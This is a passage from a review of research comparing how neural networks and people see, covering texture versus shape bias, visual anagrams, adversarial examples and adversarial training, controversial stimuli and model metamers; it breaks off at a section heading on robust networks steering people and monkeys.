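In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) argues that the conflict and suppression methods agree once the pictures are simple enough. His pictures were only 28 pixels wide. Each of the 5,000 training pictures showed either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position, so a network could predict the label perfectly from either shape or texture. He then tested the networks on pictures with the pairing reversed, pictures with only the texture, and pictures with only the shape.

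The networks classified nearly all the ordinary pictures correctly. When the pairing of shape and texture was reversed, their answers followed the texture, and they did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The results were similar on adapted versions of two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Kayyam concludes that texture bias comes from convolution itself, because small filters capture local patterns and pooling, which merges neighbouring responses, discards the exact positions that define an object's form. He argues that more data or more varied training pictures change the networks' behaviour but not this mechanism, and he proposes new designs, including networks with feedback connections.

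Kayyam's experiment is better evidence that the methods agree than of what causes the texture bias. He tested a convolutional network, a sparse version of it that keeps only the strongest responses, a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron, which has no small filters because every unit connects to every pixel. Texture alone was easier than shape alone across these designs. Kayyam notes that any reliance on texture in the multilayer perceptron has to come from the data, because it has no built-in preference for local patterns. If it relied on texture too, convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Stripes and dots may be easier to learn than the difference between a small square and a small circle.

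Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, had raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 through training alone. They reasoned that most photographs in large collections show well-lit scenes, while people see objects under much more varied conditions, and they altered ImageNet pictures accordingly. The table shows the shape bias after each step:

| Change, added to those above it | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 19.5% |
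| Colour changes | 25.8% |
| Blur | 30.7% |
| Noise | 36.1% |
| Crops that keep at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% |
| Stronger and more frequent changes | 55.2% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% |

This result holds despite the objection to the formula. Shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of all answers, while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet categories also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. Networks that replaced convolution with self-attention, the operation by which a transformer's patches exchange information, had about the same texture bias as ordinary convolutional networks.

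Kayyam could answer that 62% is still far from the human 96%, and that Hermann and colleagues' networks may have learned to ignore texture without learning to use an object's overall form. That answer is partly convincing, but the two studies also address different questions. Kayyam's study shows what networks learn when texture and shape are equally informative and nothing discourages the use of texture, while Hermann and colleagues' shows what the same kinds of network can learn when the training pictures make texture less reliable. Training also mattered in the suppression results, where a different training programme raised the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept without local shape from 28% to 62%. Training therefore has a large effect on which cue a network relies on, but shape bias cannot settle whether the design of a convolutional network limits how well it can use the layout of a whole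 object.

### Recognising the layout of a whole object

In 2022 Baker and Elder ran a direct test in which they cut silhouettes in half across the middle, flipped the bottom half from left to right and rejoined the halves. This keeps most of the local contour but changes the overall form. They concluded that deep networks do not capture the way human shape perception depends on the arrangement of parts. Doshi and colleagues note that flipping half of a symmetrical object changes nothing, and that a black silhouette can hide small differences in arrangement.

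Doshi and colleagues instead used an image generator to make visual anagrams. Each anagram is a set of 16 square pieces that can be arranged to form either of two animals, such as a wolf or an elephant. They made 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly, so guessing succeeds on about one pair in 81. A system that only added up evidence from the separate pieces would give both pictures the same label and score zero.

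The 86 networks ranged from almost no correct pairs to nearly the human level. The table gives some of the published percentages as numbers of pairs.

| Network | Training | Pairs correct, of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet labels | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures matched with text | 56 |

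The two ViT-B/16 networks have similar ImageNet accuracies, 76% and 75%, but one recognised 17 pairs and the other 56. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore does not reflect how much they differ in their use of layout. Both have the same basic design, so the difference must come from the training.

Doshi and colleagues tested networks trained on stylised images, networks trained to resist small deliberate changes to the picture, and networks that keep only their strongest responses. All three methods increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and anagram score was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

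Doshi and colleagues also restricted the middle layers of DINOv2 so that each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, and the anagram score fell sharply. The score hardly changed when they blocked only the nearby patches. The network therefore depends on long-range connections to recognise the animals. In ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces produced more similar internal values than two wolves made of different pieces, even in the last layers. The reverse was true in the last layers of EVA-CLIP, a high-scoring transformer.

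The anagrams are artificial paintings of nine animals, so a network may fail on a pair because it does not recognise that style of picture. The internal comparison makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation for ResNet-50. All the best networks were transformers, so it is unclear whether a convolutional network could reach the top scores with different training.

What people mean by shape includes more than outline and layout. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) note that many tests have focused on an object's outer contour, although its inner contours and the shading and shadows on its surface also convey its shape. Their comparison of people and networks adds these cues, which the silhouettes leave out.

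### Networks with a human-like shape bias

Most standard networks have a shape bias between 20% and 40%, and later models vary widely. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open family of networks trained on pictures and captions. Only one showed a significant preference for shape on the cue-conflict pictures, but all three preferred shape on REFINED-BIAS, as did three versions of DINOv2.

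The highest scores come from a network trained on pictures that changed roughly as a child's sight does with age. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) built the training schedule from measurements of human sight from birth to age 25. Early pictures were blurred and nearly grey, and sharpness and colour increased with the network's simulated age. They also split each picture into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and deleted the faint patterns that a person of the simulated age would not see.

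A ResNet-50 trained normally on 1.5 million pictures had a shape bias of 34%. Three versions trained on the developmental schedule reached 70%, 83% and 90%, depending on the settings. Lu and colleagues put adults at 96% and four-year-olds at about 90%. The 70% version classified 65.0% of pictures correctly, against 63.0% for the ordinary network, but the 83% version was about four points less accurate than the ordinary network. The developmental networks had a higher shape bias than every vision transformer and vision-language model that Lu and colleagues tested, including far larger ones. The same schedule raised shape bias in eight other network designs.

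The change in visible contrast mattered more than the change in blur. In one version of the experiment, the full schedule gave a shape bias of 85%, the change in contrast alone gave 73%, and the change in blur alone gave 41%. Lu and colleagues explain that strong coarse patterns carry the overall structure of an object, while faint patterns carry mostly surface detail. Shape bias was also lower when they showed the same alterations in random order.

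These networks are a good test of whether a human-like score means human-like processing. Lu and colleagues used 6,874 pictures in which parts of a natural scene together form an abstract shape. They say people recognise these shapes effortlessly. The next table shows how often each system named the shape.

| System | Hidden shape named |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, stylised training | 14.3% |
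| Large vision transformer | 17.1% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| ResNet-50, strongest developmental schedule | 36.2% |

The ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures is among the most shape-biased networks on the cue-conflict test, yet it identified fewer than one in six hidden shapes. Its internal values grouped the pictures by scene, as those of the ordinary network did. The developmental network did much better, and its internal values grouped pictures by shape, but it still missed nearly two-thirds of the shapes despite having a shape bias close to that of adults. Lu and colleagues warn that a high shape bias need not mean that a network processes shape. The two commercial systems in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

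### Texture or local shape

Burgert and Kayyam draw opposite conclusions about texture, but they disagree less about what standard convolutional networks do. Both describe a network that depends on small regions of the picture. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of small parts as local shape. Kayyam's *Position* does not treat the use of such fragments as an understanding of shape, which it reserves for the relations between parts.

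Shuffling tiles cannot show whether the surface pattern, such as fur, or the contour, such as the edge of an ear, matters more within such a region. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 6 × 6 grid gives tiles of about 37 pixels. Only about one in fifty of the possible 33-pixel windows in the original picture lies inside a single tile, and a shuffle cuts through the others. Shuffling would therefore also destroy most of the evidence available to a BagNet with 33-pixel patches, which ignores how parts are arranged. The fall to 28% shows only that ResNet-50 needs intact regions larger than a tile.

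The stronger finding is that standard convolutional networks rely much less than people do on how an object's parts fit together. This finding does not depend on style transfer, icons or the shape-bias formula. The evidence includes the rearranged silhouettes, the anagrams and the hidden shapes, and ResNet-50's internal values agree with its errors. The claim that these networks prefer texture is partly right. They still follow texture in Kayyam's simple pictures, which were made without style transfer, but the size of the preference depends on the background and the training pictures.

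Neither claim holds for neural networks in general. Some transformers trained on captions or unlabelled pictures perform close to people on the anagrams, and in the suppression test CLIP's drop in accuracy was within about three points of people's for every cue. Networks with the same ImageNet accuracy can either resemble people or differ from them, so the difference depends on how a network is built and trained.

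## Small image changes that fool networks but not people

An adversarial example usually looks to people like the ordinary photograph it came from, unlike the pictures in the cue-conflict and anagram tests, which look odd. Its maker changes each pixel by an amount that people hardly notice. A network that labelled the original correctly can mislabel the altered copy with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in 2013, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

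### Definition and robust accuracy

A colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, usually on a scale of 0 to 255. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. Many ImageNet networks take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Researchers often rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale becomes 1/255.

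Suppose a picture x has the correct label c*, and write p(c | x) for the probability that a network gives to label c. In the definition that Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use, a change δ is a successful attack if it meets two conditions:

the label c with the highest p(c | x + δ) is not c*

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Size is usually measured as the biggest change to any single number in the image, and the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. The definition uses this limit in place of a requirement that people see no relevant change, so whether people are unaffected is a separate question.

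A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can check every change, so researchers run several strong attack programs and count the pictures on which every attack fails. The true figure may be lower, because a better attack could succeed on some of those pictures.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to simple addition. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who wants a higher score raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. Every one of these changes pushes the score the same way, so

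change in score = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Take 150,528 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 4/255 per input. The score shifts by 4/255 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 23.6. In a standard two-label classifier, a score of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the first label. Subtracting 23.6 leaves −13.6, or odds of about 800,000 to 1 against it.

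Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing. If each input moved up or down by 4/255 at random, and every weight had a size of 0.01, most of the contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.06. That is why a network can cope with a grainy photograph and fail on one that looks cleaner. The number of inputs also matters, since the same weights on a CIFAR-10 picture would allow a shift of only about 0.5. (The weight of 0.01 is an illustration. Larger networks may have smaller weights, and the shift then grows more slowly.)

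Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build neural networks to behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. They tested this with a fast attack that changes every pixel by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction should increase the network's error. On pictures of handwritten digits, with ε set to 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the digits easily because the originals are nearly pure black and white.

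Linearity is probably not the whole explanation. Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks work better when they take many small steps and recalculate the harmful direction each time than when they take a single large step. If networks were truly linear, the direction would never change and the extra steps would not help.

Small image changes can also fool networks that have not been trained. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that, for convolutional networks with random weights and two possible answers, changing the image by one step in a suitable direction reverses the answer with a probability of at least 95%. For a typical image, treated as a list of numbers, the length of this step is the image's length divided by the square root of the number of inputs, up to a constant factor. For 150,528 inputs, the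 square root is 388.

The proof shows that a network's design alone can make it fragile. It concerns untrained networks, whose answers are meaningless, so it cannot show what a trained network relies on. It also requires a fixed number of layers that do not widen much from one to the next, and smooth response functions. The smoothness requirement excludes ReLU, which ResNet-50 and many other networks use.

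### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, which keeps generating altered images that fool the current network and trains the network to label them correctly. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, the error rate on images altered by their fast attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same strength left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out.

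In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and attacked each network with image changes built up over 100 small steps. The table shows each network's accuracy under attack.

| Largest change to any number | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
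| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

A single step of 1/255 reduced the standard network's accuracy to 66.5%. Adversarial training helps a great deal, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by six points, and it stops protecting the network against larger changes. Salvatore and colleagues include a network with a robust accuracy of 71% at 8/255, among the best in their comparison but still far below its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

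### Patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial attacks work because networks have learned faint patterns in photographs that actually help to predict the label. Training rewards a network for using any such pattern, so training doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over a pattern people can't see that predicts "cat" equally well.

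Ilyas and colleagues make this precise for two categories, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any number calculated from a picture, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the most harmful permitted change to each picture. Suppose the average is 0.5 for a faint texture and an attacker can lower it by 0.8. It falls to −0.3, so the texture now tends to indicate the wrong label. If the average is 0.7 for the shape of the ears and an attacker can lower it by only 0.1, it stays positive at 0.6. Ilyas and colleagues call features like the texture, which are useful but not robustly useful, non-robust.

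Their key experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to learn from:

1. Train a standard network on ordinary pictures.
2. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose another label, say "frog".
3. Change the picture slightly until the network calls it a frog. People still see a dog.
4. Store the altered picture with the label "frog", and do the same for the whole collection.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered collection, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

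Nearly every label in the new collection looks wrong to a person. In one version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, so the visible content of a picture was almost unrelated to its label. The network trained on this collection still labelled 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a normally trained network.

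The other version is a harder test. It gave every category one fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might become frogs. The visible content predicted the new label perfectly, so a network that learned from it would call ordinary dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible changes, even though an easy visible rule was available. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%, so the effect replicates, although its size varies with the set-up.

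This account also explains why a picture made to fool one network often fools others. If different networks learn the same faint patterns, a change to those patterns will mislead them all. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the collection with fixed wrong labels, then trained five network designs on it. The designs that learned most from the collection were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

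Networks of different designs seem to converge on patterns that people do not use, so their agreement is poor evidence that people solve the task the way networks do.

### Real patterns or faults in one network

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that non-robust features help a network that learns from labels, but doubt that they are useful more generally. They reason that a truly useful feature, like those people rely on, should help under many ways of learning. To test this, they made one training set with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. Networks learned from each set in four ways: from labels, by matching two altered copies of the same picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal values and divided its accuracy by the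 accuracy the same method reached with ordinary pictures.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more categories, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. Non-robust features did well only when the network learned from labels, and adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks that learned in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

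That is a fair correction to the word "useful", but the main finding still holds. When an image classifier learns from labels, the faint patterns do predict the right answer on new photographs. The dispute is about whether these patterns belong to the pictures or to the training method. On either view, the network scores well by using information that people cannot see.

Li and colleagues also dispute a claim by Ilyas and colleagues, who rebuilt the training pictures to contain only what an adversarially trained network used and reported that normal training on these pictures gave a robust network. Li and colleagues tested such networks with a stronger set of attacks and found little robustness. Crawford and colleagues also found little. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0% for a network trained on rebuilt pictures and 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They think the rebuilt pictures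 still contain non-robust patterns, which normal training picks up again.

Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that non-robust features explain every attack. They cite adversarial examples by Nakkiran that do not use such features and from which a new network learns almost nothing. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs and developed a way to distinguish them from attacks that use non-robust features. They train four more copies of the attacked network, which differ only in their random starting values, and run them on the altered picture. If the copies also change their answers, the attack has altered a pattern that they all learned; otherwise, it exploits a flaw specific to the attacked network.

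Their measure is about 0 when the copies' answers do not change. It is about 1 when the copies' answers differ as much between the original and the altered picture as between two ordinary pictures from the two categories. The table counts a successful attack as a bug if it scores below 0.10, the loosest of three cut-offs that Crawford and colleagues report.

| Largest change to any number | Bugs, standard network | Bugs, adversarially trained network |
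|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Attacks that change an image very slightly mostly exploit bugs in a standard network. At the usual limit of 8/255, nearly all attacks alter patterns that other copies of the network share, which favours the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

Bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues built attacks designed not to fool the copies. When they then applied the mild flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, the network returned to the correct label in 86% of cases. When they did the same after an ordinary attack, the network kept the wrong label 95% of the time. There is probably no sharp boundary between the two types, as Crawford and colleagues acknowledge. And since the copies share a design as well as training pictures,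 a pattern common to all of them could still be a quirk of that design.

### All the images that a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all possible images to which a network gives a probability above 0.9 for "cat", instead of the small region around one photograph. To sample this set, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image in the direction that raises the probability of "cat", keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until the probability passes 0.9. Repeating this from many different noise images gives a collection of "cats".

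They then estimate how many independent directions the collection varies in. One of their measures is the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (sum of all λ)² ÷ (sum of all λ²)

where each λ is the variance of the images along one independent direction. If the images varied equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio would be 10² ÷ 10 = 10. The other measure uses the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, and it underestimates the dimension when the true value is high. The table gives both for CIFAR-10, where the maximum is 3,072.

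| Set of images in one category | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images that a standard network confidently accepts | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images that the most robust networks confidently accept | about 250 | at least 150 |

Almost all the images that the standard network classifies as cats look like noise to people. The same holds at higher resolution, where the participation ratio for a standard ResNet-50 was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, gave a similar result, and its participation ratio was no different for the caption "a photo of a bedroom" than for a string of random letters.

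Salvatore and colleagues propose that this is why adversarial examples exist. A set that extends in nearly every direction fills so much of the space of possible images that some "cat" lies close to any picture, including any picture of a dog. If they are right, networks with smaller sets should be more robust, and their sets should lie further from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% upwards. In the network with a robust accuracy of 71%, a few categories had participation ratios of 80 to 140, and some of the sampled images were recognisable as a horse, dog or deer. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the ratios ran from about 1,400 to 3,000 and the samples were unrecognisable.

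The correlation is striking, but the argument has several weak points. One is the sampling method, which starts from noise that already varies in all 3,072 directions and stops as soon as the network is confident. A standard network becomes confident after only a small change to the image, so its samples keep nearly all the variation of the noise. The figure of 3,060 may therefore largely reflect how close any noise image is to one the network classifies as a cat, which would make the two predictions less independent than they appear.

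The human side of the comparison is also not equivalent, because Salvatore and colleagues measured photographs of cats, whereas the network's set contains every image it would call a cat. People also accept cartoons, sketches, tinted photographs and photographs covered in static, so the set of images they would call cats must have a higher dimension than 10 or 20. That set presumably excludes pure noise, so it is probably still much smaller than a standard network's set, but nobody has sampled it in the same way.

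Salvatore and colleagues support the link between dimension and distance with a simplified model, in which the squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises. An attack of the usual size, which changes each of 3,072 numbers by 8/255, has a squared length of only 3. The model therefore predicts the correct direction of the effect but does not show that such attacks should succeed. None of this establishes cause, because adversarial training could separately make networks robust and shrink their sets.

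Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, produces the same kind of image by starting with a photograph that the network labels correctly and making large, visible changes that keep the label the same. The CIFAR-10 network still gave the right label every time, with a confidence of nearly 1, even when the changes were about as large as the content of the picture. Many of the pictures had become coloured noise.

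The evidence about people is thin, since only five took part in a pilot test and the main figures come from other networks used as substitutes. A separately trained network recognised 48.5% of the most heavily altered pictures but only about 15% of pictures with random noise of the same size, so Borji's method preserves some of the object. Adversarial training did not help against these images, which suggests that it makes a network's answers stable near ordinary pictures without teaching the network to reject images that people cannot identify.

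### Whether people are immune

Adversarial examples can influence people who see them only briefly, although most accounts assume that people are unaffected. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made adversarial examples using networks whose first stage they had adjusted to resemble early human vision. They chose images that fooled many different networks and showed them to people under a time limit. The images influenced which categories people chose, which suggests that the fast early stages of human vision respond to some of the same patterns as networks do. The result does not show whether the images would influence people who can look for as long as they like.

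Zhou and Firestone's 2019 finding about meaningless-looking images is weaker evidence that people and networks share a weakness, because people can choose the best label from a list without mistaking the image for that object.

In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people, with no time limit, two versions of the same photograph, each altered to make a network give a different label. When asked, for example, which version looked more like a cat, people chose the one aimed at "cat" more often than the 50% expected from guessing, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. So people are sensitive to these changes without being aware of them.

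The effect on people is nevertheless far smaller than the effect on networks. In Crawford and colleagues' experiment, changes of up to 3 steps out of 255 cut a standard network's accuracy from 94.1% to 3.7%. Veerabadran and colleagues found only a slight preference when people had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, which is a much weaker effect than misclassifying an image.

Part of this difference may come from how the tests work. An attack on a network uses the network's own weights to find the most harmful change. Nobody can do that with a human brain, so experimenters have to test whether images made to fool networks also fool people. A fairer comparison would limit the attack on the network in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues tried something close to this with handwritten digits. Their network mislabelled 89.4% of the images designed against it and 40.9% of those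 designed against an adversarially trained network. The limit roughly halved the error rate but left an effect that nobody has reported in people at any comparable level of visibility.

Experiments on monkeys come closer to a direct attack. In 2022, Guo and colleagues developed a way to design image changes that disrupt the responses of individual neurons in the macaque visual system. The neurons were about as easy to disturb as the artificial units in adversarially trained networks. This is surprising if one assumes that human vision is reliable because individual neurons respond reliably.

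Animals may resist these small changes because their judgements draw on very many neurons, and a change tuned to disturb one neuron leaves most of the others alone. But a network's answer also depends on many units, and an attacker can still find a change that misleads all of them together. It is unknown whether such a change exists for a whole brain. Experiments on people so far show only that they are at least slightly susceptible, and don't establish an upper limit on how far a better-designed image could mislead them.

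## Robust classifiers that still categorise images differently from people

Adversarial training makes a classifier's answers more stable under small image changes, which reduces the most conspicuous difference between networks and people. Other differences may remain, because the training only requires stable answers near the training photographs, and most possible images are not near any of them. Researchers need other test images to learn how a robust network (one trained in this way) classifies images far from those photographs, and the results depend heavily on how they choose the test images.

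### Images on which two networks disagree

Accurate networks give the same answers to almost all ordinary test photographs, so those photographs can't show which network is more like a person. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) therefore build images that two networks classify differently.

They pick two networks, A and B, and two labels, such as the digits 7 and 3. Then they start from random noise and adjust the pixels to raise this score:

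score = the smallest of p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3) and 1 − p_B(7)

Here p_A(7) is the probability network A assigns to the image containing a 7. Suppose A gives 0.95 to "7" and 0.02 to "3", while B gives 0.90 to "3" and 0.15 to "7". The four quantities are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.85, and the score is the smallest of them, 0.85. A score is high only when both networks are confident and contradict each other. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75 and asked people what they saw. Nobody has to decide the right answer beforehand, because two contradictory answers cannot both match a person's.

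In the first experiment, 30 people judged 720 such images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. Images built from two ordinary classifiers usually looked meaningless to people, although each network confidently detected a digit. So did images built using a network whose training had included many pictures without digits. When one network of the pair had received a form of adversarial training, the images contained traces of real digits, and people tended to agree with that network.

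A second experiment used seven networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The two adversarially trained networks predicted people's judgements better than the ordinary classifiers did. The best predictor was a network that had learned to model both the images and their labels. But no network in either experiment predicted a person's judgements as well as other people's judgements did.

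### Robust ImageNet classifiers compared with people

A search over pixels often produces unrecognisable images when both networks are robust. Confidently labelling such an image differs from what a person would do, but the comparison is a little unfair because classifiers learn to tell lions from ships, not to reject unrecognisable images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) therefore searched only among images that BigGAN could produce. BigGAN is a network trained on ImageNet that turns a list of random numbers and a chosen category into a picture.

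They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers: two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-L. To make each image, they assigned different target categories to two classifiers, such as "lion" to one and "container ship" to the other. A program then searched for image generator settings that led both classifiers to give their targets high probabilities, trying 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds. They kept the three most controversial images for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered category pairs, giving 1,008 images.

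Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each image. They chose between the two target categories with no time limit and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

Each classifier predicted people's choices at about chance (48.6–51.3%) on images built to make it disagree with another model. The majority choice of the other nine participants predicted each participant's choices 85.0–86.8% of the time. Ambiguous images do not explain the result, because the classifiers matched people only 45.3–54.5% of the time even when all ten participants agreed, and did no better on choices that participants called certain.

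Because these images were selected for disagreement between networks, a score near chance is weak evidence of how often a network departs from people in general. If two networks each match people on 90% of a large set of images with two possible answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 18% of the images (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Exactly one network matches the person on each of those images, so each network scores 50%. Two networks that matched people on 99% of the images would also score 50% on the roughly 2% where they disagreed.

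The test can show whether one network is much closer to people than its rival. If the first network matched people on 99% of images and the second on 90%, they would disagree on 10.8%, and the first would match people on about 92% of those. The four scores in the real experiment had to average about 50%, but any one of them could have been far higher. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose choices followed one of the classifiers, with a realistic amount of variation, and that classifier scored 85.5–87.9%. With real participants, no classifier stood out in this way, so none is close to being a correct model of human categorisation.

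Seventeen other robust classifiers, which had no part in making the images, give a fairer estimate of the gap. They matched individual participants on 67.3% of choices on average, and the best reached 73.2%. Pairs of participants agreed with each other on 81.3%. Comparing single networks with single people avoids giving the human side the advantage of a majority vote. The comparison still isn't neutral, because the images came from a search for cases that divide robust networks rather than cases that divide people. The 14-point gap applies to these odd generated images and would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

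The 17 classifiers also agreed with one another on only 67.2% of the images, about as often as they agreed with people. They had all learned to label the same categories and resist similar attacks, but they had not learned the same boundaries between categories. Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between two measures of the networks' agreement with people and the networks' size, ordinary accuracy or accuracy under attack.

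One proposed explanation is that adversarial training does not directly teach a network where to put the boundary between, say, lions and ships for images far from natural photographs. People classify many of these images consistently.

### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, study model metamers, which are images that look quite different from the original to people but produce the same responses inside the network. They are the opposite of adversarial examples. The name comes from perception research, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people cannot tell apart.

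To make a metamer, researchers choose a photograph and a stage of the network, and record that stage's responses to the photograph. They then adjust the pixels of a random noise image until it produces almost the same responses. Later stages receive only what this stage passes on, so their responses match too, and the network gives the image the same label as the photograph. If the network ignores the same differences as people, people should also put the metamer in the photograph's category.

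Feather and colleagues tested this on ten standard vision networks by asking people to assign each image to one of 16 categories. People recognised the metamers made from early stages, which closely resemble the photographs. Their accuracy fell at later stages and was near chance at the last ones, where many metamers look like noise. Networks trained without labels gave much the same result. So did networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which means that correcting the preference for texture does not remove this difference. Listeners also could not identify late-stage metamers from two networks that recognise spoken words.

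Feather and colleagues found that people recognised metamers from adversarially trained vision networks more often than metamers from the standard versions, for every network and every version of the training they tried. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. But late-stage metamers were still less recognisable than photographs, and people chose among only 16 categories, which makes even badly distorted images easier to categorise correctly.

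Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One smoothed its internal maps before shrinking them, and the other had a first stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. The smoothing version had much more recognisable metamers, though mainly at its intermediate stages. Resisting small changes to an image therefore seems to be a separate ability from ignoring the same large changes that people ignore.

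Much of the difference is specific to each network. Other networks generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50, and across all the networks, the metamers that were hardest for people to recognise were also hardest for other networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Late-stage metamers of a single network were unrecognisable, but an image adjusted to match several networks could be natural-looking and recognisable. Matching several networks presumably rules out many of the odd images that match only one of them.

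The search method also affects which images are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search that does not follow the network's gradients, the directions in which its responses change fastest. For the late layers of standard networks, it found images that observer networks identified far more accurately than the metamers. The images that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph therefore include recognisable ones. The metamer experiments show that unrecognisable ones exist and are easy to reach from noise, but not that most of the equivalent images look like noise.

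People might also have metamers specific to each individual, but nobody can make them without full access to a brain. Feather and colleagues think these metamers are not inevitable in a recognition system, because changes to training and design reduced them considerably.

### Robust networks can steer people and monkeys

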